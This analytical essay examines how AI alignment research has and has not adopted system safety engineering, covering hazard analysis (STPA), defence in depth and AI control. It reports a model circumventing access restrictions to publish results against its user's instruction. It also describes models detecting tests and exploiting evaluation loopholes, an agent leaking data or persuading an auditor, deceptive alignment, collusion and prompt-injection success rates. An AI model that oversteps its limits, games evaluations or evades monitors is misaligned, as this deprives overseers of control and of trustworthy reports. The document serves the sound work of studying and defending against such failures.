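Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, two of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda, also helped write its best-known successor (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* divided the field into four areas. The first three were robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (detecting hazards) and alignment (steering a model towards the right objectives). The fourth covered risks in how people and institutions handle AI systems. The 2021 version called it "external safety", and the June 2022 revision renamed it "systemic safety".

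The area contained the same two projects under both names. One was to use machine learning for cybersecurity, such as detecting intruders, finding flaws in code and eventually repairing them. An AI system runs alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks into that software may be able to take control of the AI. The other project was to use machine learning to help political leaders and military command centres make better decisions.

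Hendrycks and colleagues supported the second project with an argument Leveson could have made. They pointed out that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, but that misunderstandings during the Cold War brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Likewise, a reliable AI system would not ensure safety if the institutions directing it made poor decisions. The critics accuse alignment researchers of missing this distinction between reliability and safety.

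The agenda's remedy, however, was more machine learning. It proposed systems that forecast world events, which researchers could test by checking whether a system given only earlier data predicts the turning points of history. It also proposed advisory systems that point out considerations a leader has overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues said they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers, which is a fair reason for choosing such projects, and that policy work would be integral to safe deployment. Even so, the agenda treated institutions as users of new models and included no research on how a command centre divides up responsibility or handles bad news.

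Hendrycks and colleagues argued against simply adopting existing engineering methods. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, so they expected software methods not to carry over to machine learning. A trained model has no separate modules to inspect, and a short patch cannot make it free of errors. Leveson developed STAMP because she thought older methods did not suit systems full of software, so she would agree that hardware methods had not carried over. But the argument about machine learning concerns the model's internals, and many of the critics' demands, such as protected channels for people who report dangers, do not depend on those internals.

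### Leveson's diagram in a paper on existential risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed openly from system safety in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They complained that the literature on existential risk from AI relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". They adapted one of Leveson's control diagrams, described safety as an emergent property of a complex sociotechnical system, and advised against searching for a single root cause. They listed several factors that contribute to accidents, including poor safety culture, pressure to release products, understaffed safety teams, unwise leaders and alarm fatigue, in which operators receive so many warnings that they ignore them. This meets the standard for a concession because they cited the critics' literature and found fault with their own field's practice.

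Some of the borrowing is loose. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger and cite Leveson's book for it, although she defines a hazard as a state of the system. The difference has practical consequences. A toxic chemical is a source of danger wherever it is, whereas "the chemical is outside its tank while people are nearby" is a state that designers can set out to prevent. They then break risk down with a formula from disaster management:

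Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, the exposure by building its plant far from towns, or the vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment is supposed to reduce the hazard, monitoring to reduce the exposure, and robustness to reduce the vulnerability, while systemic safety reduces all three.

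They also measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose that existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who admit that this is simplistic, calculate that one more nine makes a catastrophe ten times less likely and lets civilisation last ten times as long on average. The arithmetic works if *p* is the chance that civilisation as a whole avoids a catastrophe. It doesn't work if *p* is an AI system's reliability in Leveson's sense, which nobody can convert into safety.

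Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the systems view to argue that researchers should not all have to show a direct link between their work and some way an AI might fail, because indirect causes matter too. They are right, but dropping this requirement makes it harder to say what does not count as safety research. Their solution is a separate test, in which researchers show that a method improves a measure of safety without making the model more capable in general. For example, a method should improve anomaly detection by more than better image classification would explain. The test is sensible, but it covers only the model and not the setting in which it is used.

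The paper ends each of its main sections by applying the new concepts to anomaly detection, which Hendrycks had already worked on for years. Nine of the twelve research directions proposed in its appendix concern models. The other three, listed under systemic safety, are machine learning for cyberdefence, machine learning to improve leaders' judgement, and AI systems that cooperate well. None of the twelve is a study of safety culture, even though the paper quotes Leveson as calling it the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Hendrycks took up organisations in later work, but in 2022 the concession changed how he and Mazeika described research much more than which research they recommended.

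### Public money for research beyond the model

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests frontier models, went further by funding research. Its grant programme began at the Seoul summit in May 2024 with up to £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. In *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, AISI acknowledged that it had focused on models until then. It wrote that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate, and called for "a systems-focused approach".

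AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* also describes safety science within engineering as a related field and refers readers to a 2022 chapter by Dobbe, one of the critics. Few documents from any organisation that employs alignment researchers come as close to a concession. The institute added a second programme but continued its tests of models and did not repudiate them.

However, the programme defined its subject differently from Dobbe. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies, and the key infrastructure within them, from the risks that come with AI. Dobbe instead treats the AI as one component of the system under analysis, along with the people who run it, and the analysis could lead to the conclusion that nobody should install the AI.

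The call for proposals was broad enough to include work like Dobbe's. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* asked for safety measures "beyond the models", such as technical solutions, guidelines, monitoring, information sharing and new forms of governance. The institute received more than 300 applications, so there was no shortage of researchers who wanted to do this work. It chose 20 projects and gave each up to £200,000, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. The first round cost at most £4 million, less than half the announced sum, and a grant of £200,000 won't support a team inside a hospital or a bank for long.

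### Different subjects under one name

"Systemic safety" therefore refers to several kinds of work. If a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency, a researcher who followed the 2021 agenda might build a machine-learning tool that protects the hospital's network from intruders. Someone with an AISI grant might study how hospitals keep working when a model that many of them depend on fails. An engineer trained by Leveson would begin with a loss, such as a patient who dies because nobody read an urgent message, and then look at who could notice a wrongly sorted message, what information that person has, and whether they have time to act on it.

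The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" in yet another sense, for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. These effects come from the use of AI across a whole economy, and could occur even if every hospital ran its own model well.

All of this work is useful, and some of it overlaps. A hospital that has practised working without its model is more resilient in AISI's sense and better at controlling a hazard in Leveson's. But because all of it is called systemic safety, a funder can truthfully report spending more on systemic safety even if nobody it pays has analysed the hazards of an actual workplace.

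### The International AI Safety Report after Dobbe's complaint

Two international documents in 2025 organised safety around defence in depth, the use of several safeguards in series so that one failure does not cause a loss. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a conference in Singapore that April, sorted research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control, meaning monitoring AI and intervening after deployment. The other document was an update to the first International AI Safety Report. Dobbe had criticised the original report for treating a finding about reliability as one about safety.

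In this update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described four layers of protection. Developers first train a model to behave well, then put filters around it in a product. After release, they watch for misuse with tools such as watermarks, which mark text or images as AI-generated. The last layer is society's ability to resist harm or recover from it. The update mentioned that layer for completeness and left the discussion to the next edition, which gave it its own section.

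Dobbe's complaint about reliability still applies to much of the update. For example, the update reports how often attackers succeed with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model reads. The rate had been falling, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. This rate measures how consistently a model resists attack, but the harm from a successful attack depends on what the model is connected to, which might be a search box or a company's payment system.

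The update came closer to Dobbe's view on the importance of the setting. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the effectiveness of training methods varies across deployment settings and uses. They also wrote that important gaps remained in the evidence about how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers release new models too quickly for anyone to test safeguards under realistic conditions. But they did not go as far as Dobbe, who demands that requirements be derived from the setting.

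The 2026 edition moved away from the critics in one respect. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition had covered. One reason they gave was that a United Nations panel and other bodies were assessing the broader concerns. But Raji and Dobbe had asked researchers to count such effects, including those of building a model. Their examples were the millions of faces that developers collect to train face recognition and the badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

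Several people from the critics' side worked on both documents. Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal who has studied how safety engineering methods apply to machine learning, was in the update's writing group and was one of four core writers of the 2026 edition. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers to both. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

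The contributor lists don't record who wrote or changed which passage, so they show that the critics had access but not how much influence they had. Still, inviting a report's critic to review the next edition shows that the criticism was thought worth hearing.

### When the setting changes the behaviour

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating generative AI in three layers. They credited system safety with the insight that context determines whether a capability causes harm. The first layer covers what a model can produce, the second what happens when people use it, and the third its effects on institutions and society once many people do. For false medical information, evaluators would measure how often a model produces it, whether readers believe and act on it, and what happens to public health when millions of people consult the model.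 Weidinger and her colleagues surveyed existing evaluations and found that most covered only the first layer.

This was a clear concession from inside a leading developer, and it influenced other agendas. AISI cites it alongside Dobbe's chapter as a foundation of systemic AI safety. But capability testing, the first layer, takes much less time and effort than the others. A team can run a capability test overnight, while a study of how nurses use a chatbot requires recruiting nurses, getting a hospital's permission and working for several months. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the study is finished.

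The first layer has since become less trustworthy for another reason. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

This reason for caring about the setting differs from Leveson's. Her gun works the same way everywhere and only the consequences differ, whereas a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in testing and in use. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues compared this danger to Volkswagen's cars, which the company had designed to get past emissions monitoring. The usual remedy is to watch the product in real use, which system safety also recommends.

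### A long-running agent inside OpenAI

OpenAI followed this practice in 2026, after its pre-deployment evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in one of its models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that can work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI saw the behaviour after giving some of its staff limited, monitored access to the model.

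Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. In one case, a user told it to share its results only inside the company. The rules of the public contest it was working on called for publishing them, so it found a way around the restrictions on outside access and published them. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but a deployment that was supposed to be internal affected people outside the company within hours or days.

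OpenAI traced part of the problem to safeguards that checked one action at a time. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added monitoring that follows a whole task, can pause it, and asks the user to review it. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

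In STAMP's terms, the old safeguards were a controller with an inadequate process model, because they represented the AI as a series of separate actions. The new monitoring has most of what Dobbe says a controller needs, including the power to stop the process. But OpenAI does not mention Leveson or safety engineering here, apart from the phrase "defense in depth", and it appears to have changed its approach in response to the failures rather than the critics.

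The repair also gave the user the job of deciding, when the monitoring pauses the model, whether the alarm is false and the work can continue. OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative, and that it has been tuning the safeguards to interrupt less often without weakening them. This is reasonable, because too many false alarms cause the alarm fatigue that Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about. A safety engineer would want to know how often users read the log before they press "continue", since Uber's managers had a similar check on their test drivers and rarely used it.

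### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Research agendas have broadened since 2016, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in dependable computing, argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that the focus of AI assurance has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They blame the way engineers build products, and describe systems ranging from those that use AI only for perception to those that use it for everything.

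A self-driving car is near one end. It contains a lot of conventional engineering, so its designers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check its behaviour with separate software while the car is running. Next come single-purpose systems, such as those for logistics. Because the purpose is known, engineers can identify the hazards, work out how dependable the system has to be and design safeguards to match. Then there are products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model, so people expect the safeguards to be inside the model. At the far end are general-purpose agents that can do almost any office work. For many of their tasks, nobody can specify a correct result in advance, and people can only recognise one when they see it.

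This explains how researchers may list more and more problems outside the model while companies sell products that consist almost entirely of the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that training cannot make a language model dependable enough. They argue that everything it writes is a hallucination, and that further training only suppresses the harmful and useless ones. They say this training is bound to be imperfect because the model has a huge number of rare defects. They therefore call aligning opaque systems an intractable problem. They recommend that regulators concentrate on the deployed system and its application, and that engineers divide systems into separate parts, monitor the AI from outside and provide ways for it to fail safely.

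Where AI does most of the work, checking its output will probably take more AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and ask for AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and can be shown to be more reliable. Showing that an opaque checker is reliable is a smaller version of the problem they call intractable. Building a reliable checker may still be easier, because some answers take less skill to check than to find. Conventional software can verify a mathematical proof, for example. This advantage mostly disappears for a business plan or a letter to a patient.

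They also don't dismiss work on models as thoroughly as their slogan suggests. They tell readers to stop trying to align models, but they also call internal tuning "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. OpenAI's experience supports the second statement better, since the company both retrained its model and built monitoring around it.

They are least convincing about the future. They consider artificial general intelligence remote and describe the focus on existential risk as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. Seven months after they presented the paper, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. But more capable agents, if anything, strengthen their case for engineering whole systems, because such agents can find their way around a safeguard that sits in only one place.

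### Whose deployment?

"Deployment" means different things in these documents. For OpenAI in July 2026, it meant employees using a model on the company's own systems. In the November 2025 update, it has a broader meaning that includes building a model into a product and adding filters, but the safeguards still mostly monitor the AI's inputs and outputs. Dobbe and the other critics mean a particular workplace, with its staff, its routines and the people its decisions affect.

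A case from Raji and Dobbe illustrates the difference. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool, built with IBM's Watson, that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so the tool learned from official guidelines and published studies instead. Its advice was often too general to help doctors, and it adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018, American regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

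The Houston project ended before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients. Monitoring of the kind OpenAI now uses would have found little wrong, because the tool was hardly used. The problems were in how the tool fit the clinic, and only someone who knew the clinic could have seen them. IBM's genomics product did better because matching patterns in large amounts of consistently recorded data suits machine learning, and choosing that use did more for safety than any safeguard.

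A developer's own organization is the natural place to begin, because the developer has access and staff there and can pause a model within hours. Some dangers, such as an agent escaping its restrictions, also arise there. But the lessons don't necessarily apply to customers. An OpenAI engineer looking at a paused session knows what the model was supposed to do and may well understand the code, while a receptionist at a clinic might have neither advantage.

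Outside the perimeter, it may be hard to say where one system ends and another begins. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger predicts that people will plug AI into everything in an unprincipled way, as they already do with software, and will connect components that they neither understand nor control. He also describes a "ditch of danger". People have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't very useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes more useful, and the incentive to deploy it grows before anyone can trust it. If he is right, progress on the model can make the setting more dangerous, because people will give the model more important work. An agenda that treats alignment and systemic safety as separate areas will tend to miss this.

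Bloomfield and Rushby propose a practical link between the two sides. Developers would give application builders access to the evidence about a model's safety, along with technical connections for adding their own checks. A hospital, or whoever else bears the risk, would still have to identify its own hazards, but it could then judge the model against them.

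## Do alignment researchers now carry out hazard analysis, or only use its words?

Since 2024, a few small groups have analysed AI systems with STPA, the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's accident model. Some of them work close to alignment research, but none has used inside information to publish an analysis of a frontier developer's system. Developers and alignment researchers have been much quicker to adopt defence in depth, partly because a company can add safeguards without studying how they interact.

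### A coding agent and its reviewer

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide to the method, which has four steps. Suppose an AI company uses an agent to write code for its own systems. An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent proposes a change, and a human reviewer approves or rejects it. Afterwards, another model, the monitor, reads the record of the agent's work and reports anything suspicious to a safety team.

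The analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they cannot accept. Here, one might be the loss of the company's control over its own software. Next they look for hazards, the states of the system that could lead to that loss. One hazard is that the company is running code with a serious flaw or a hidden backdoor. The analysts then restate the hazard as a safety constraint: the company must not run such code.

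The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who controls what. The safety team sets the rules for everyone else and can stop the agent. The engineer instructs the agent, and the reviewer controls what enters the codebase. Each controller also needs feedback. The reviewer sees the proposed code and the agent's explanation of it, and the safety team gets the monitor's reports.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every action on the diagram, the analysts ask how it could cause a hazard in four ways. For the reviewer's approval, the answers might be:

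| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The reviewer does not approve an urgent repair, so the flawed code stays in use |
| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | The reviewer approves a change that contains a backdoor |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The reviewer approves a change before the monitor's warning arrives |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The reviewer lets the agent merge small changes unasked, and forgets to withdraw the permission |

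Finally, the analysts identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. For example, a reviewer might approve a change too early. If the review takes ten minutes and a warning takes half an hour to reach a person, the change may be running before anyone sees the warning. The reviewer may also assume that no warning means the monitor found nothing, when it has not finished checking. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a false belief of this kind.

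A test of the model alone would miss this hazard. The company could give the agent a thousand tasks and count the backdoors, but the count would be the same whether the monitor's warnings arrived before or after approval. It could also test the monitor separately and find that it catches nearly everything, yet still miss that a warning can arrive too late. The company could remove the hazard by blocking each change until the monitor has finished. This would delay each change by half an hour, so someone would have to defend the rule against engineers in a hurry.

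The half-hour delay is realistic. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a typical developer's safeguards from public documents and estimated that human review came around 30 minutes after a session ended. They noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had described monitoring that took place after the agent finished. The monitoring OpenAI described in July 2026 shortens this kind of delay because it can pause a task under way.

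### Sepsis alarms, insulin pumps and storyboards

One of the earliest of these studies came from the critics' side. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems: a simple statistical model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies; a Canadian system that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give a diabetic patient; and image generators as used by artists who draw storyboards for videos.

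Rismani, the lead author, met monthly for eight months with two researchers in the insulin system's field, one of whom worked on its algorithms. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. She had much closer contact with the people who build and use a system than anyone did in the later studies of frontier AI.

The four steps carried over, but Rismani and colleagues had to adapt them. They added losses that a handbook for aircraft or power plants would not emphasise, such as a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity. They also found that a component can change roles. A sepsis alarm normally advises the doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them. Finally, they found a kind of loss scenario that traditional analyses rarely cover, in which retraining or new uses change a model's capabilities faster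 than anyone updates the safeguards.

The image generators were the hardest case because people can use them for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues therefore analysed how someone makes and publishes a particular output, such as a storyboard, including how they choose the prompt and decide whether to publish. Narrowing the use this way makes the analysis possible, but it would have to be repeated for other uses. This partly answers Dobbe's worry that a hazard analysis needs a stated use.

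The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. They checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts, which is a weaker test than the blind trial at the fertiliser plant. Dobbe co-wrote the study, so it shows critics developing their own method for AI rather than alignment researchers conceding anything.

### Mylius brings STPA to AI control

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the study with the closest ties to alignment research. It concerns AI control, a branch of safety research that looks for safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to cause harm. Several AI control researchers had sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for a research agent inside an AI company. The danger was that the agent might leak the sensitive code it could read.

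Simon Mylius did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote the sketch, supervised him, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was among the reviewers. So people from both fields took part, though Mylius doesn't report that any developer's alignment team did.

Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. He chose four unsafe control actions and asked what could cause them. Some causes were technical, such as a bug that stops a command from erasing the agent's memory when nothing checks whether the command worked. Another cause was human error, in which the agent persuades an auditor to accept work the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious.

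The most telling scenario concerns management. The team responsible for the safeguards detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because an important research project is unfinished. Its members believe that extra monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The data gets out even though the technical safeguard worked. Kroll and colleagues describe the same problem when they ask for safety work to have power over decisions. Mylius reached it by starting from a scenario that alignment researchers had written.

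His study is a demonstration, and he is careful not to overclaim. His longer search found more causes than the original sketch, as expected, since the sketch was never meant to be complete. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis also starts close to the model. All four hazards he prints are things the agent does, such as installing a backdoor, rather than states of the system. The later steps consider the wider system, once the diagram includes the people and teams.

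Mylius also examined whether the method is practical for companies. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. But the pilot was about keeping Google's services running, so it is weak evidence of how much work the method would take for a frontier model. Mylius suggests that a developer assign one or two people to a single threat, train them for a few weeks if necessary, and compare the hazards they find with those it already knows. This would be more useful than another demonstration, because it would show what STPA adds to existing practice.

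### Loss of control as an engineering problem

Alignment researchers often use "loss of control" for a future in which people can no longer direct or stop AI. In STAMP, every accident involves inadequate control, so the phrase there also covers much more ordinary events. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the two meanings in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, written for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact. They wanted to give people who run AI systems prompts for their own hazard analyses.

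They took the simplest arrangement, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and examined each part in turn. Many of alignment researchers' fears turned up as errors in the controllers' process model. For example, operators may believe that an AI pursues one goal when training has given it another, and tests may not distinguish the two. A deceptive AI may behave well in tests and differently in use.

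Other entries in their table do not require the AI to have bad aims. An organisation may rely so heavily on an AI that nobody will turn it off. A government may relax a rule because there have been no accidents, when in fact the rule prevented them or the country was lucky. Listing these alongside deception is useful because a company that prepared for only one kind of failure could still lose control through the other.

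However, Barrett and colleagues say they do not try to solve alignment, and that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards. They considered only systems already in operation, and left out multiple agents, AIs that improve themselves, and the layers of management and regulation above the operators. Leaving out management excludes much of what the critics want developers to examine. Their only demonstration was a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses AI to scan chats for bomb threats. They found the table, which they had written themselves, easy to apply.

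They also considered whether STPA can work for an AI much more intelligent than the people in charge. They point out that a chief executive already controls an organisation that is collectively more capable than any individual, but they admit that an AI could be far faster and could deceive on a much larger scale. If an analysis finds no control structure that would work, they suggest using it to persuade designers not to build the system.

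Carlucci and colleagues, supported by a mentoring programme for alignment research, came closer to the hypothetical coding agent example above. They used STPA and two related methods, and first treated developers' published safety policies as a description of who is supposed to control what. The policies didn't name who held several important powers, including the power to pause or restrict a model. They let someone approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but named nobody who could cut a deployment back. The companies may well have such people and not mention them.

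The STPA part identified eight hazards. In one scenario, the safety team sees that it should stop an agent, but the agent does the damage while the team goes through a required approval procedure. In another, engineers stop examining an agent's work because it has been good so far. The remaining method is used to find trouble that builds up through ordinary work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may check only whether the two match. Over months, people can also come to judge the agent's later work against its own earlier code and tests.

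All of this came from public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of it happens at a real company. They reported dropping two of their proposed patterns that turned out to be unrealistic or just ordinary software quality problems. The method for gradual trouble assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it doesn't cover the possibility that worries alignment researchers most.

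They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and another instance to group them into about 30 types. This saves a lot of work, but the model may miss the same dangers that its users do. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) deals with this problem by running STPA on an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards it found included a report sent out with unresolved errors and a misleading system description that steers the analysis.

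### From a list of hazards to a working rule

A hazard analysis protects people only if someone changes the system in response. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a change might look like for an agent that manages a calendar. In its example, a user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

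Asking another model to check the emails would make such a leak less likely, but Doshi and colleagues, who work at universities, want to make it impossible. They label each piece of data private or public and put a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program keeps private data out of any email to a person who should not see it, or asks the user first. They described this setup in a formal language and had a computer search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks without the program's rules but none with them.

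The guarantee depends on correct labels, and so far it covers a mathematical model of the agent, not a working product. The approach also suits narrow agents best. Doshi and colleagues say the requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard to state, and that agents may be unsuitable for some high-stakes jobs, which is also Dobbe's view.

Their version of STPA is rather thin. They identify the people affected, the losses they would suffer and the behaviour that could cause those losses, and then write requirements. They describe neither a diagram of who controls what nor the four questions about each action. These steps may be unnecessary for a calendar, but they brought management into Mylius's analysis.

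### Who has adopted it?

None of these studies reports that a frontier developer has adopted its results. In 2025, Mylius found that the developers' safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues were still recommending that developers adopt one. The group doing this work is also small. Sean Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control studies, and both acknowledge advice from Mylius.

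A company could be using STPA privately, but it would have little to gain from hiding it. Outsiders mostly reward other safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), crediting a broader set of model evaluations and its work with external testers. Both are worthwhile, but a company could do them without drawing the control structure that STPA requires.

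The law may put stronger pressure on companies to carry out hazard analysis. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to follow a structured process for listing systemic risks, and to use information that does not come from the model. STPA would be one way to organise that work, but a company that adopted it only to comply with the code would not be conceding the critics' argument.

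### Several safeguards, one cause

Defence in depth has spread much further. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a shift among alignment researchers, many of whom used to look for a single solution to the alignment problem. Now Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth in its plans against misuse, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, presents that research as one layer of protection among several.

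Alignment researchers have changed their position by giving up the search for a single solution. But using several safeguards instead is common in nuclear power and many other industries, and system safety engineers are wary of relying on it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on MIT's system safety site, says that the most effective measures usually remove a hazard or make it less likely without adding backups. For example, a designer can choose a harmless material, simplify the system, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Backups can also cause problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the extra software that managed the two.

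Backups help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses have one cause in common, which defeats all three at once. That cause accounts for 2% of cases. Each safeguard also misses another 8% or so for reasons of its own, so the total is about

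(0.2 × 0.1) + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or 2%.

About twenty times as many dangerous cases get through, although each safeguard is exactly as good as before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three safeguards let through | Four safeguards let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in twenty | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| One in five | 2.1% | 2.0% |
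| All | 10% | 10% |

In this example, a company would gain far more by reducing the common share from one in five to one in twenty than by adding another safeguard. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would still score 90%, so the company would have to test them together on the same cases. Even then, the tests could underestimate the risk if a capable attacker, or the AI itself, looked for the cases that all of the safeguards miss.

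The common cause need not be technical. In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, the same policies set the agent's permissions, the reviewers' duties and the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. A company under pressure to work faster might gradually loosen all three, each for a sensible reason. The safeguards would then weaken together while the diagram stayed the same. Hazard analysis and defence in depth therefore have to be used together, because somebody has to look for what the layers have in common.

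### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai, who work at universities in Bochum and Bonn, asked this question about alignment techniques themselves. They took seven techniques and considered whether each would fail under seven conditions:

- Safety costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
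- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their verdicts can be summed up as follows:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
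| Learning from AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
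| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AIs, then trains a new AI on the combined results | 2 |

The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, but each of five conditions makes all three fail. All three also adjust the same model, so using them together hardly creates three separate barriers. Poor generalisation to new situations makes every technique fail except Scientist AI, whose main weakness is that companies would probably have to accept a much less capable system.

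Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because only poor generalisation clearly defeats both. But when they wrote, nobody had shown that debate could be built into a leading general-purpose model. They therefore recommend research on whether the two can work together, even if some other technique looks better on its own.

The counts rest on two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and not on experiments. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent, because its table marks neither deception nor collusion as a threat to iterated amplification, while according to its text both could defeat it. More importantly, two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions, so a shared weakness is a reason to suspect a common cause of failure but not a measure of one. The study also leaves out monitoring and the organisation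 around the model, where a company might find safeguards that fail for different reasons. Still, a list of safeguards doesn't show whether they would fail for the same reasons, and the researchers knew of no earlier study devoted to that question.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Leveson would object to putting probabilities on such failures at all. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she discusses the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Several protective systems, including the refrigeration unit and the flare tower, were out of operation at the same time. An analyst who treated these failures as independent would have multiplied their probabilities and concluded that the accident was almost impossible. Leveson argues that they were related because they followed from the same kinds of engineering and management decisions.

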